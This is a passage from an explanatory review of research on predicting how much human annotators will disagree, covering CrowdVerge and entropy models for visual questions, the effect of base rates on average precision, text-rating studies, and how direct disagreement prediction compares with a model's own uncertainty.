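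### From yes or no to predicted entropy

A yes/no label discards much of the information in ten answers. Ten answers can split in 42 ways, and the nine-of-ten rule gives 40 of these the same label. A question that divides annotators between two popular answers may need different handling from one that draws ten different guesses.

Terao and colleagues make the related objection that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that a rule made for ten annotators would need adjusting for a dataset with a different number. Entropy needs no threshold, but it still depends somewhat on the number of annotators, since its maximum is 3.32 bits with ten and 2.32 bits with five.

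Yang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict answer entropy. They suggest that a teacher could use the prediction to judge whether a question about a painting would start a debate, or that a blind person could find out that "What is in this can?" needs rewording. Their main model kept the features of the CrowdVerge forest and added two groups:

- **Parts of speech.** The model counts how many words in the question belong to each of 15 grammatical categories, such as singular nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs. Descriptive words may help people identify the same thing. Questions about the past or future may depend more on imagination than on what is visible.
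- **Image content.** An object-recognition network, Inception-v3, produces 2,048 numbers for each photograph. Yang and colleagues compressed these to 100 with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the combinations of values that vary most.

They combined the features by linear regression:

predicted entropy = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature and each w is a weight that the model learns from the training questions. For example, if the weight for "why" as a first word were 1.2, starting a question with "why" would add 1.2 bits to the prediction. In early tests, linear regression was more accurate than the other methods that Yang and colleagues tried. However, with these features, a linear regression gives the number of objects the same effect whatever the question is, whereas a decision tree could ignore that number unless the question begins "how many".

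Yang and colleagues also trained a neural model with the same LSTM and VGG16 design as before. Both models used 250,000 training questions and 214,354 test questions from the second version of VQA, and 6,408 training questions and 1,601 test questions from VizWiz. For comparison, they treated CrowdVerge's disagreement score as if it were a prediction of entropy.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual entropy. A correlation of 1 means the plotted pairs of values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

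| Model | VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| CrowdVerge | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Neural model | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression | 0.63 | 0.29 |

On VQA, the regression's predictions account for about 40% of the variance in entropy (0.63²), compared with 21% for CrowdVerge (0.46²). This comparison puts CrowdVerge at a slight disadvantage, because it wasn't trained to distinguish mild from severe disagreement. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting entropy, because Yang and colleagues also changed the features and the learning method.

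The neural model is better evidence that the new target helped. Its design was the same as in 2017, when it was slightly less accurate than the forest. After training on entropy, it had a correlation of 0.59, well above CrowdVerge's 0.46. The two studies used different versions of VQA and different accuracy measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How large the errors are

A correlation of 0.63 still leaves large errors on individual questions. Terao and colleagues calculated the entropy of the recorded answers for the same 214,354 test questions. Converted to bits, the mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.98. Predicting the mean for every question would therefore give a root-mean-square error of 0.98 bits. With a correlation of 0.63, the best linear rescaling of the regression's predictions reduces this to 0.98 × √(1 − 0.63²), or 0.76 bits. That is still more than the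 0.47 bits between unanimity and a nine-one split. The regression can help sort questions by how much disagreement to expect, but it can't reliably predict the split for a particular question.

Correlation also doesn't reflect errors of scale. If a model's predictions were all twice the true values, its correlation would still be 1. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the average absolute error, apparently after rescaling entropy to run from 0 to 1. On VQA, this error was 0.18 for the regression, 0.30 for random guessing and 0.45 for the neural model. The neural model's predictions rose and fell with the true values but were badly wrong about their size. It could still have been useful for choosing the most contested questions, but not for estimating how many bits of disagreement each one would produce.

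Some of the remaining error comes from sampling noise in the target. In classical test theory, a predictor's correlation with a noisy measurement cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability. If the reliability of VQA entropy were 0.8, for example, the limit would be 0.89, and a correlation of 0.63 with the recorded entropy would correspond to about 0.70 with the true entropy. The actual reliability is unknown because measuring it would require a second set of ten answers per question.

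Results were weaker on VizWiz. Yang and colleagues suggest this was partly because its training set had about one fortieth as many questions as VQA's. Hand-picked features gave the regression an advantage on VQA, but on VizWiz the neural model had the higher correlation (0.36 against 0.29). This gap is probably not due to sampling error, since the standard error of each correlation is only about 0.02 with 1,601 test questions. The regression still had the smaller absolute error on VizWiz (0.19 against 0.22). Neither correlation is high, and even the neural model's predictions account for only about 13% of the variance in entropy.

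### Later approaches

CrowdVerge and the entropy models predate the large pretrained models that now process both text and images, so their accuracy is not a good guide to what is possible today. Later researchers changed both the models and what the models predict.

Some work on visual questions has studied targets related to disagreement. Terao and colleagues identified questions that are difficult for models by grouping them according to the entropy of the answers that three question answering models predicted. They used no disagreement labels for training. Chen and colleagues proposed predicting whether all the valid answers to a question refer to the same region of the picture. Such a system might tell a blind user that the question could refer to more than one thing in the photograph.

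*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reports an experiment for text that closely resembles the 2018 entropy study. It predicts how much people's ratings of offensive language, hate speech and toxic comments will vary. Instead of hand-picked features, it uses a pretrained sentence-transformer, a network that converts a whole text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

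They compared two ways of predicting the variance of the ratings. One model predicted the variance directly. The others predicted the share of annotators who would choose each rating, and the researchers calculated the variance from those shares. For the direct model, the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was 0.39 for offensive language, 0.42 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. The best correlations from the other models were almost the same, at 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31.

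These correlations are lower than the 0.63 on VQA, but the gap may come from the datasets rather than the newer model. Disagreement may be easier to predict on VQA because visual questions include many easily recognized kinds, such as "why" questions, while every comment in a toxicity dataset gets the same question. The targets may also be noisier, since most comments in the toxicity dataset had only five ratings and those in the offensive language dataset had about four on average. The hate speech dataset had about 11 ratings per item and the highest correlations, which is consistent with this explanation, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

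Zhang and Çöltekin also tried to predict whether annotators would form two opposing camps. Their opposition index is

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where the three probabilities are the shares of annotators who choose the low end, high end and middle of the scale. The index is 1 when half choose each end, and 0 when nobody chooses one of the ends. In one example, three people rated a joke about Donald Trump and fake news as not offensive and three rated it as offensive, which gives an index of 1. The models often underestimated the index for such divided items and found them harder to predict than others.

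A predicted distribution can show whether annotators split into two camps or hold a broad spread of opinions, which a single entropy or variance value may not show. Other models predict how each annotator will respond. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes models that combine a numerical representation of the item with one of the annotator. Disagreement then appears as a difference between annotators' predicted responses. These models require data on who gave each label, which CrowdVerge does not.

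Researchers have also begun to use large language models to predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes three ways to estimate the share of people who would give a text a particular label: fine-tuning a model on human responses, asking a model for the share in a prompt, or sampling several answers from a model and counting how many give that label.

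## What question wording, answer type and image content contribute

CrowdVerge and the entropy models use both the question and the photograph. On VQA, nearly all of their accuracy comes from the wording of the question. On VizWiz, the photograph and the question are about equally informative, but neither is very useful.

### Agreement by answer type

VQA's three answer types differ widely in how often people agree. The table shows the percentages that Gurari and Grauman found for photographs and for clip-art scenes.

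| Answer type | Share of questions about photographs | Photographs: at most one dissenter | Photographs: unanimous | Clip art: at most one dissenter | Clip art: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38% | 74% | 54% | 74% | 57% |
| Number | 12% | 49% | 35% | 79% | 65% |
| Other | 50% | 35% | 22% | 36% | 22% |

People have fewer ways to differ on a yes/no question. "Yes" has no common synonym and no more detailed version, which nearly rules out two of the most common causes of disagreement. The 74% agreement reflects a real consensus, because if ten people answered by tossing coins, at least nine would match only about 2% of the time. Gurari and Grauman suspect that the remaining quarter are subjective questions, such as whether a picture looks scary.

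The kind of picture made a large difference to agreement only for number questions. Agreement on these was 49% for photographs and 79% for clip art, while agreement on yes/no and other questions was almost the same for both. Gurari and Grauman explain the gap by noting that photographs more often show many objects, and large counts are harder to get right. Workers wrote different questions for the two sets of pictures, so this is not a controlled comparison, but without that explanation it would be hard to see why only number questions differed so much.

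Counting also accounts for more than half of the 6-point gap in overall agreement between photographs (51.6%) and clip art (57.6%). If people had agreed on 79% of the number questions about photographs, overall agreement on photographs would have been 3.6 points higher (0.12 × 30). Most of the rest of the gap arises because clip art has fewer questions of the "other" type.

Answer type helps predict disagreement, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variance in the nine-of-ten label on photographs, based on the percentages in the table. People agreed on more than a third of "other" questions and disagreed on a quarter of yes/no questions, so a good predictor also has to distinguish between questions of the same type.

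### What the opening words reveal

A question's opening words help predict disagreement within an answer type as well as between types. "What room" and "why" questions both have answers of the "other" type, yet they were at opposite ends of the CrowdVerge forest's predictions. A "what room" question has few likely answers, each with a standard name, and the right one is usually obvious from the photograph. The answer to a "why" question is a cause, which a photograph seldom shows, and people can describe even the same cause in many ways.

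Questions that start with "where" can get different answers even when the picture is clear. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example "Where are the baby elephants?", which people answered with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". All three answers can be true at once. The question doesn't specify what the location should be relative to.

Question length is a less certain clue. Longer questions may be more precise, but Bhattacharya and colleagues noticed that long questions in VQA could confuse people, as in "What weather related event can be seen under the clouds in the horizon?" Neither Gurari and Grauman nor Yang and colleagues tested length separately from the other question features, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

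### Question features against image features

Gurari and Grauman retrained both versions of CrowdVerge on the question alone and on the photograph alone, then tested them separately on yes/no, number and other questions from VQA. The question was more useful than the photograph for all three types. Adding the photograph to the question helped only the random forest, and only on number questions.

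This exception fits the random forest's image features, which only estimate how many prominent objects are visible. The neural version had no explicit object count, and Gurari and Grauman found that adding the photograph did not improve its predictions for any answer type.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with their linear regression. On VQA, the correlation between predicted and actual entropy was 0.09 with image features alone, 0.62 with question features alone and 0.63 with both. Question features alone therefore account for about 38% of the variance, and adding image features raises this to only about 40%.

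On VizWiz, by contrast, image features alone had a correlation of 0.21, question features 0.20 and both together 0.29. The corresponding shares of variance are 4.4%, 4.0% and 8.4%. The combined share equals the sum of the other two, as one would expect if the photograph and the question provided separate information.

One reason for the difference is that VQA has several questions about each photograph, while VizWiz has only one. In VQA, a model that sees only the photograph has to make the same prediction for every question about it, whether the question asks what color a bus is or why the bus stopped.

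Yang and colleagues suspect another reason is that many VizWiz photographs are so blurred that annotators unanimously call the question unanswerable, which makes blur a sign of agreement. This can only be part of the explanation, because poor photographs are also a common cause of disagreement on VizWiz. Perhaps annotators agree when a picture is completely black but disagree when a label is half-legible, because some guess and others give up. A model would need to distinguish degrees of blur to predict disagreement well from it.

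For the network that predicts causes of disagreement, adding the photograph to the question similarly raised the mean score on VizWiz but not on VQA. The scores for one cause, an answer missing from the picture, are especially informative because detecting it would seem to require the picture.

| Input | VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4 | 33.7 |
| Image only | 29.5 | 50.7 |
| Question only | 58.9 | 54.7 |
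| Question and image | 58.0 | 62.5 |

On VQA, the network made its predictions mainly from the question. It had presumably learned to recognize questions that can seldom be answered from a photograph. On VizWiz, the photograph improved the predictions. A question about an expiration date, for example, may be easy or impossible to answer depending on which side of the carton faces the camera.

These results reflect how much the image networks of the time could extract from pictures and how well simple models could use it, so they don't show that pictures have little effect on whether people agree. A modern model that can read the label on the carton could gain much more from the image.

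### Average precision and the base rate

CrowdVerge predicted disagreement with the highest average precision on "other" questions, followed by number questions and then yes/no questions. Gurari and Grauman suggest that wording largely determines whether people disagree on "other" questions, while predicting disagreement on yes/no questions may require common sense.

However, the base rates of disagreement are in the same order. Annotators disagreed on 65% of "other" questions, 51% of number questions and 26% of yes/no questions. Random guessing scores about the base rate, so it would also score highest on "other" questions.

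Suppose a ranking has reached a point where it has found a share R of the questions with disagreement and has wrongly included a share F of the questions with agreement. If π is the base rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

If R is 0.6 and F is 0.2, precision is 85% for "other" questions, 76% for number questions and 51% for yes/no questions. The ranking separates the two classes equally well in each case, and precision differs only because the proportion of questions in each class differs. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) points out that this relationship lets us predict the whole precision-recall curve for a new ratio of positive to negative cases.

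To see the effect on average precision, imagine a predictor for which F always equals R². By the time it has found half of the questions with disagreement, it has also included a quarter of the others. Averaging its precision over all values of R gives

average precision = π ln(1/π) / (1 − π)

The table applies this formula to the three base rates. These are hypothetical scores, not CrowdVerge's.

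| Answer type | Base rate | Average precision | Points above chance | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 65% | 80 | 15 | 43% |
| Number | 51% | 70 | 19 | 39% |
| Yes/no | 26% | 47 | 21 | 29% |

A predictor that is equally good at all three answer types would therefore produce the same order that Gurari and Grauman observed. Simple corrections don't solve this problem, because subtracting the base rate makes yes/no questions look the most predictable, while dividing by the remaining room for improvement ranks "other" questions first again. Comparing the causes of disagreement by possible improvement requires the same caution, since their base rates range from below 1% to 95%.

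ROC-AUC is a fairer measure. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random question with disagreement above a random question with agreement, so it doesn't depend on how common disagreement is. The imaginary predictor scores 0.67 on every type. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which ROC-AUC is 0.934 in two groups, but average precision is 0.918 in the group where half the cases are positive and 0.463 in the group where 5% are.

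Average precision can still be useful if researchers compare the groups at the same base rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* describes a "normalized precision" that does this. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating R and F from the test set and then calculating precision for the relevant base rates. In small test sets, the chance level can be slightly above the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) calculates that a random ranking of 200 cases, half of them positive, has an expected average precision of 0.512.

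The order of the average precision scores is not evidence that disagreement is easier to predict for "other" questions than for yes/no questions. It may still be easier, because "other" questions have openings as different as "what room" and "why", while yes/no questions tend to begin with a few similar words, such as "is" and "does". The finding that questions are more useful than photographs doesn't have the same weakness, because Gurari and Grauman compared the two inputs on the same questions.

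High base rates can also inflate other measures. Zhang and Çöltekin tested whether their models could tell which texts would get at least two different ratings. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All the models had an F1 score of about 0.92 when predicting whether ratings of toxic comments would differ. About 85% of the comments had differing ratings, so a program that always predicted "different" would have a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and the same F1 score (1.7/1.85 ≈ 0.92). The models were no better than this program at the yes/no decision. Their predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.31 with the variance of the ratings, which is better evidence that they had learned something.

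### Transfer between VQA and VizWiz

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a regression trained on one dataset could predict entropy in the other. The table shows the correlations.

| Features | Trained and tested on VQA | Trained on VizWiz, tested on VQA | Trained and tested on VizWiz | Trained on VQA, tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Question | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
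| Both | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The correlation for the VQA-trained regression fell from 0.63 on VQA to 0.13 on VizWiz. The correlation for the VizWiz-trained regression was nearly the same on both datasets, at 0.29 on VizWiz and 0.28 on VQA. Training on blind people's questions may therefore produce a more general predictor.

On both test sets, however, the regression trained on the other dataset explains only about a fifth as much of the variance in entropy as the one trained on the same dataset. On VQA, the VQA-trained regression explains 40% of the variance and the VizWiz-trained one explains 8%. On VizWiz, the VizWiz-trained regression explains 8% and the VQA-trained one explains 2%. The VizWiz-trained regression kept its correlation when tested on VQA because disagreement there is easier to predict, which made up for the poor match. The fraction for VizWiz is a rough estimate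 because its test set was small.

What the models learned from images did not transfer at all. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer partly to differences in photo quality between the datasets. A model trained on VizWiz could learn to recognize signs of a flawed photo, but such flaws are rare in VQA.

Some of what the models learned from questions transferred, although people word their questions very differently in the two datasets. VizWiz users spoke their questions into a phone, often politely, and Gurari and colleagues' examples show how this weakens the link between opening words and answer type. "Can you please tell me what the oven temperature is set to?" starts like a yes/no question but asks for a number. "Is this air conditioner on fan, dehumidifier, or air conditioning?" starts with "is this" but has three possible answers. Some recordings also cut off the opening words,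 which the regression relies on most.

Some of the shortest VizWiz questions are repeated with different images, and a question-only model has to make the same prediction each time. For example, "What is this?" appears twice among the published examples, once with the answer "10 euros" and once with "unanswerable".

Agreement also means something somewhat different in the two datasets. VizWiz annotators could agree that a question was unanswerable. The VQA instructions did not offer that reply, and annotators were more likely to guess when a question could not be answered. A regression trained on VQA may therefore predict disagreement on questions where VizWiz annotators agree.

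The VQA regression learned from about 40 times as many questions, which complicates the comparison, but the extra data didn't help it on VizWiz. It had probably learned to recognize how crowd workers write when asked to stump a robot. CrowdVerge's correlation also dropped, from 0.46 on VQA to 0.06 on VizWiz. Anyone who wants to predict disagreement on a new benchmark should first test the predictor on a sample of that benchmark's questions.

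### Text features in 2026 studies

When annotators answer the same question about every text, the question's opening words can't help predict which texts they will disagree on, so a predictor has to rely on each text's content.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied four English datasets of hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity ratings. They started from 327 linguistic features, including word counts, sentiment and grammatical categories, and added lists of abusive words and information about the annotators. Their regression models estimate how each feature affects an individual annotator's rating. The models can show why annotators rate the same text differently, but they don't predict disagreement directly.

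Five of the seven effects distinguishable from noise in the offensiveness dataset were linguistic features, as were 11 of the 15 in the hate speech dataset. But the two datasets shared only one of these effects, the number of words with negative sentiment.

Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of one of the toxicity datasets into two halves and fitted a model to each. Although the comments were the same and the annotators were similar, only about half of the effects appeared in both models. No linguistic feature had a clear effect by itself in either model, and many of the effects involved a text feature combined with an annotator characteristic.

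Such combinations make disagreement hard to predict from text alone. In the offensiveness dataset, hateful words had little effect on younger annotators' ratings, but the effect grew with age. A comment full of such words might therefore divide a mixed-age group but get similar ratings from a group of 20-year-olds. A text-only predictor learns the average result for the annotators in its training data, which may be wrong for a different group.

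Some patterns arise only from which annotators happened to label which items. In the hate speech dataset, comments with many misspellings, slang terms or non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model could learn this connection and apply it to data where it doesn't hold.

In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested a narrower set of features on natural language inference, a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Choi used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people.

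The features describe words such as "not", "every", "few" and "most", which change what can be inferred from a sentence. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", because replacing "dogs" with a more general word keeps the sentence true, but "No dogs bark" does not imply "No animals bark". Annotators who only check whether the second sentence describes the same situation in more general terms could get the second kind of inference wrong, while more careful annotators get it right.

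On average, annotators disagreed slightly more about sentences with words that block or reverse the simple pattern, but Choi found that mistakes by the program that identified these words could account for most of the difference. For individual pairs, a four-way classification of the second sentence accounted for only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in entropy. A model with 20 features for both sentences accounted for 5.0%. Its ROC-AUC for identifying pairs with above-median entropy was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

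The table compares rank correlations between predicted and observed disagreement. For the three rating tasks, it shows the best result among the models Zhang and Çöltekin tested.

| Task | Input | Typical labels per item | Measure of disagreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | Question features | 10 | Entropy | 0.62 |
| VizWiz | Question features | 10 | Entropy | 0.20 |
| Hate speech | Full text | 11 | Variance | 0.45 |
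| Offensive language | Full text | 4 | Variance | 0.39 |
| Toxic comments | Full text | 5 | Variance | 0.31 |
| Natural language inference | 20 formal features | 100 | Entropy | 0.21 |

Sampling noise can't explain much of the low correlation for natural language inference, where each pair has 100 labels.

Text may predict disagreement better than Choi's result suggests, because the features deliberately ignore what the sentences are about. The dataset also includes only pairs on which three of the five original annotators had agreed, so it lacks the clear cases that are easiest for a predictor to separate from the rest. But Choi also cites a study of tweet sentiment by Abdulmumin and colleagues (2026), in which linguistic features had no meaningful association with agreement. Whether annotators had worked at the same time mattered more.

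In Choi's study, the dataset a sentence pair came from also predicted entropy better than whether its second sentence contained words like "not" or "most". The pairs came from two older datasets, one of which had noticeably higher entropy. In a regression that included both factors, the dataset made a difference of about 0.25 bits, and the presence of such words made a difference of about 0.03 bits.

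## Predicting disagreement directly or reading it from a model's uncertainty

CrowdVerge and the entropy models learned from recorded disagreement. Anyone who already has a model that answers the questions could, with less work, use its uncertainty to predict disagreement. If the model gives "tan" a probability of 51% and "white" 49%, people may also be split. This only works if models are uncertain about the same items that divide people.

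### A model's uncertainty and people's disagreement

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the item itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned. A model's output probabilities combine the two. Researchers usually measure aleatoric uncertainty by how much annotators disagree.

Annotator disagreement and model uncertainty can each occur without the other. A model that learned from majority labels may be almost certain that a picture looks scary, even though people are divided. An odd camera angle may make a model uncertain about an object that everyone can see is a truck. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) looked at the images for which their model's uncertainty was mostly epistemic. Many showed objects from unusual angles or in tight crops, and people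 identified them easily.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, counted how often each case occurs. They trained eight image classifiers on two tasks and compared the classifiers' answers with human annotators' answers. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each with about 50 labels. FER+ has faces, each with up to ten judgments of its expression.

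| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |
| Both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |

The 50.4% overstates the problem, because one dissenter among 50 people makes an image "divided", and most of the divided CIFAR-10H images were only mildly contested. Correlations that account for the degree of disagreement were also modest. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and the entropy of the human labels was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

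Language models show a similar mismatch. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) wrote 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several (such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one too vague to answer. When a question had several right answers, the models' uncertainty rose even if they could answer correctly, because N equally good answers each get a probability of only 1/N. When the question was vague, the models usually picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence. The study did not collect human disagreement, but people would probably give different answers to both kinds of question, while the models' uncertainty would rise only for those with several right answers.

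### The direct method and the classifier route

Raghu and colleagues compared two ways of predicting disagreement when each training item has labels from several people.

In the classifier method, a model learns to predict the share of people who will choose each label, and a formula such as 1 − Σ pᵢ² turns those shares into a disagreement score. In the direct method, researchers apply the formula to the recorded labels before training, and the model learns to predict only the resulting score.

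Raghu and colleagues proved that the two methods give different results when annotators have information that the model lacks, even though both methods use the same formula and the same labels. A doctor, for example, may know a patient's medical history, while the model has only a photograph.

Let O be everything the doctors know about a case, x the part that the model receives, and p(O) the shares of doctors who would give each grade. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the methods would predict

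direct method: average of U(p(O)) over all cases with the same x

classifier route: U(average of p(O) over all cases with the same x)

where U is the formula for disagreement. The direct method scores each case and then averages, while the classifier route averages the cases and then scores the result.

By the theorem, the direct prediction is correct on average, and the classifier route is too high for any concave U, meaning one whose graph bends downward like an arch. Entropy, variance and the chance that two answers differ are all concave functions of the answer shares. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. A concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function, because a straight line between two points on an arch runs below the arch.

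Suppose annotators unanimously answer "yes" to half of a set of cases and "no" to the other half, but all the cases look identical to the model. Annotators agree on every case, so the true disagreement score is 0. The direct method trains only on scores of 0, so it predicts 0. The classifier trains on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, so it predicts 50% for each. Its disagreement score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible for two answers.

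For this measure, the error equals the variance of each answer's share across the look-alike cases, summed over the answers. Here the share for "yes" is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.25. The variance for "no" is the same, which brings the total to 0.5.

The table shows that the error varies with how much the look-alike cases differ, so it can change how cases are ranked.

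| Look-alike cases | True average and direct method | Classifier route |
|---|---|---|
| Half unanimous "yes", half unanimous "no" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half split 90–10, half split 10–90 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| All split 80–20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All split 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier method wrongly predicts more disagreement for the unanimous cases than for those that split 80–20. The direct method ranks the groups correctly, but it can't separate cases within a group. If half of the look-alike cases had a true disagreement score of 0 and half had 0.5, it would predict 0.25 for all of them.

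### Retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 1 (none) to 5 (most advanced), and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. Most photographs had one to three grades. On more than 20% of them, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

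The researchers kept the photographs of 20% of the patients for testing. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well each model ranked high-disagreement photographs above the rest. The table compares the two methods on three measures of disagreement. For the first two measures, it shows the strongest version of each method.

| Measure | Classifier route | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two grades differ | 76.6% | 78.1% |
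| Variance of the grades | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Entropy of the grades | 75.5% | 77.2% |

The direct method scored higher in every comparison, but by only 1.5 to 4.2 points. Part of its lead on variance came from improvements to the direct model. When both methods used the same image network without additions, the direct method scored 72.9% and the uncertainty-based method 70.6%. The direct model did this with less training data, since it could learn only from photographs with at least two grades.

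The test also departs from the theorem in a way that could favor the direct method. Raghu and colleagues got poor results when they trained models to predict the raw scores, so they divided the scores into "high" and "low" and trained on those classes. For the chance that two grades differ, the cutoff was 0.3, which any difference among two or three grades exceeds. The test used the same classes, so the direct models had been trained on the exact task, while the classifiers had not.

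The direct models' lead does not seem to come entirely from training on the same measure they are tested on. A direct model trained to predict variance still beat the best classifier at predicting whether grades would differ (77.3% against 76.6%), and one trained to predict whether grades would differ beat it at predicting variance (73.3% against 70.6%).

The best direct models still relied on a trained grading classifier, since they were small networks that took their inputs from one of its late layers. When Raghu and colleagues used the classifier's final outputs as inputs instead, the ROC-AUC for predicting differing grades fell from 78.1% to 75.9%. This suggests that the classifier's last step discarded some of the information about disagreement in its internal features.

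### Cases with an adjudicated diagnosis

Doctors can agree on a wrong grade, so Raghu and colleagues also used a small set of photographs with an adjudicated diagnosis. Three doctors graded each photograph separately and then discussed it until they reached a consensus. Most of these photographs also had more than ten individual grades, usually from specialists.

The models had to identify photographs on which the most common individual grade differed from the consensus. The best direct model scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%. When the question was only whether the patient needed a specialist, the scores were closer, at 86.2% and 85.5%. Every direct model beat every classifier in all five versions of this test, although none of them had trained on adjudicated diagnoses.

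The researchers then ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades were, on average, from the consensus. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the true one, compared with 0.66 for the best classifier. A ranking based on the grades of four randomly chosen doctors reached 0.64, and one based on five doctors reached 0.68. A direct model could do about as well as five extra opinions at finding the patients who most needed a second look, but it could not provide a diagnosis.

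### Beyond hidden information

The theorem does not directly cover visual questions, because VQA annotators saw the same question and image that a model receives. Raghu and colleagues did test one case that, by their account, had no hidden information. They used pictures of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), gave each image one of four levels of blur, from none to strong, and drew three simulated labels for it. With no blur, all three labels were correct. At the strongest level, each label had only a 52% chance of being correct. The chance that the three labels did not all match was 0%, 22%, 68% or 85%, depending on the blur.

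The direct method reached 88.0% on SVHN, compared with 75.8% for the classifier method. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 85.3% and 79.1%. These leads are much larger than those on retinal photographs. A likely reason is that the direct model only had to estimate how blurred a picture was, while the classifier also had to learn to recognize the digit. Maps of which pixels influenced each model indicated that the two relied on different features.

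This suggests but does not prove that the direct method has a wider advantage than the theorem guarantees. By design, a single visible property, blur, determined the chance of disagreement in the experiment. Disagreement about real questions has many causes, and some are much harder to detect. Some information may also have been hidden after all, because the simulated labels clustered around the true digit, which a strong blur can make unreadable.

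The theorem's argument extends beyond its original setting, because Jensen's inequality applies whenever a model treats different cases as the same, for any reason. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a model can ignore part of its input and still be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the average outcome for the cases it groups together. For example, a classifier that uses only the wording can't distinguish the two VizWiz questions that both read "What is this?" but have the answers "10 euros" and "unanswerable". It would have to divide its probability between those answers and predict disagreement, even if the annotators were unanimous on each question.

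The advantage the theorem describes should therefore shrink as models improve. A model that could tell the banknote from the unreadable picture would no longer average the two, and both methods would give the same score. CrowdVerge's 12-point lead over an answering model's confidence dates from 2017, when image features were much weaker.

### Learning from pairs of answers

One label per item is not enough to separate disagreement from a model's ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with X-rays of bones that may need a cast. If a model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each scan in a group, either every scan is ambiguous or half the bones clearly need a cast and the rest clearly don't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels would be "yes" and half "no" in both cases.

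A second independent opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, because the two doctors will differ half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their model predicts two people's answers to the same item, and it may use the first answer when predicting the second. They call this "cheating", because a model that already knew how people's answers were distributed would gain nothing from the extra information. For an answer y, they measure the model's ignorance as

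p(y) × [p(y after one person has answered y) − p(y)]

For the clear scans, a first "yes" raises the probability of a second "yes" from 0.5 to 1, so the value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The value for "no" is also 0.25, and the total of 0.5 equals the classifier route's overestimate of disagreement in the earlier example. For the ambiguous scans, the first answer doesn't change the probability of the second, so the value is 0. On CIFAR-10H, estimates from pairs were more accurate than those from several existing uncertainty methods.

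Two answers are enough to estimate the chance that two people differ, but estimating entropy requires more. When Ahdritz and colleagues adjusted a classifier with groups of labels for CIFAR-10H images, its estimates of human entropy improved as the groups grew, with a clear benefit beyond two. The number of possible label combinations also grows quickly. Ten possible labels give 100 ordered pairs, while a visual question system with 1,000 possible answers would have a million. Predicting only whether two answers match avoids this problem, and is effectively the direct method.

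### Later comparisons

In most later studies, a model's ordinary uncertainty has been a mediocre predictor of annotator disagreement. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 uncertainty methods on labeled photographs from ImageNet. For almost all of them, the uncertainty estimates had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of annotators' labels. Formulas meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty did not help much, because the two estimates had a correlation of at least 0.78 with each other.

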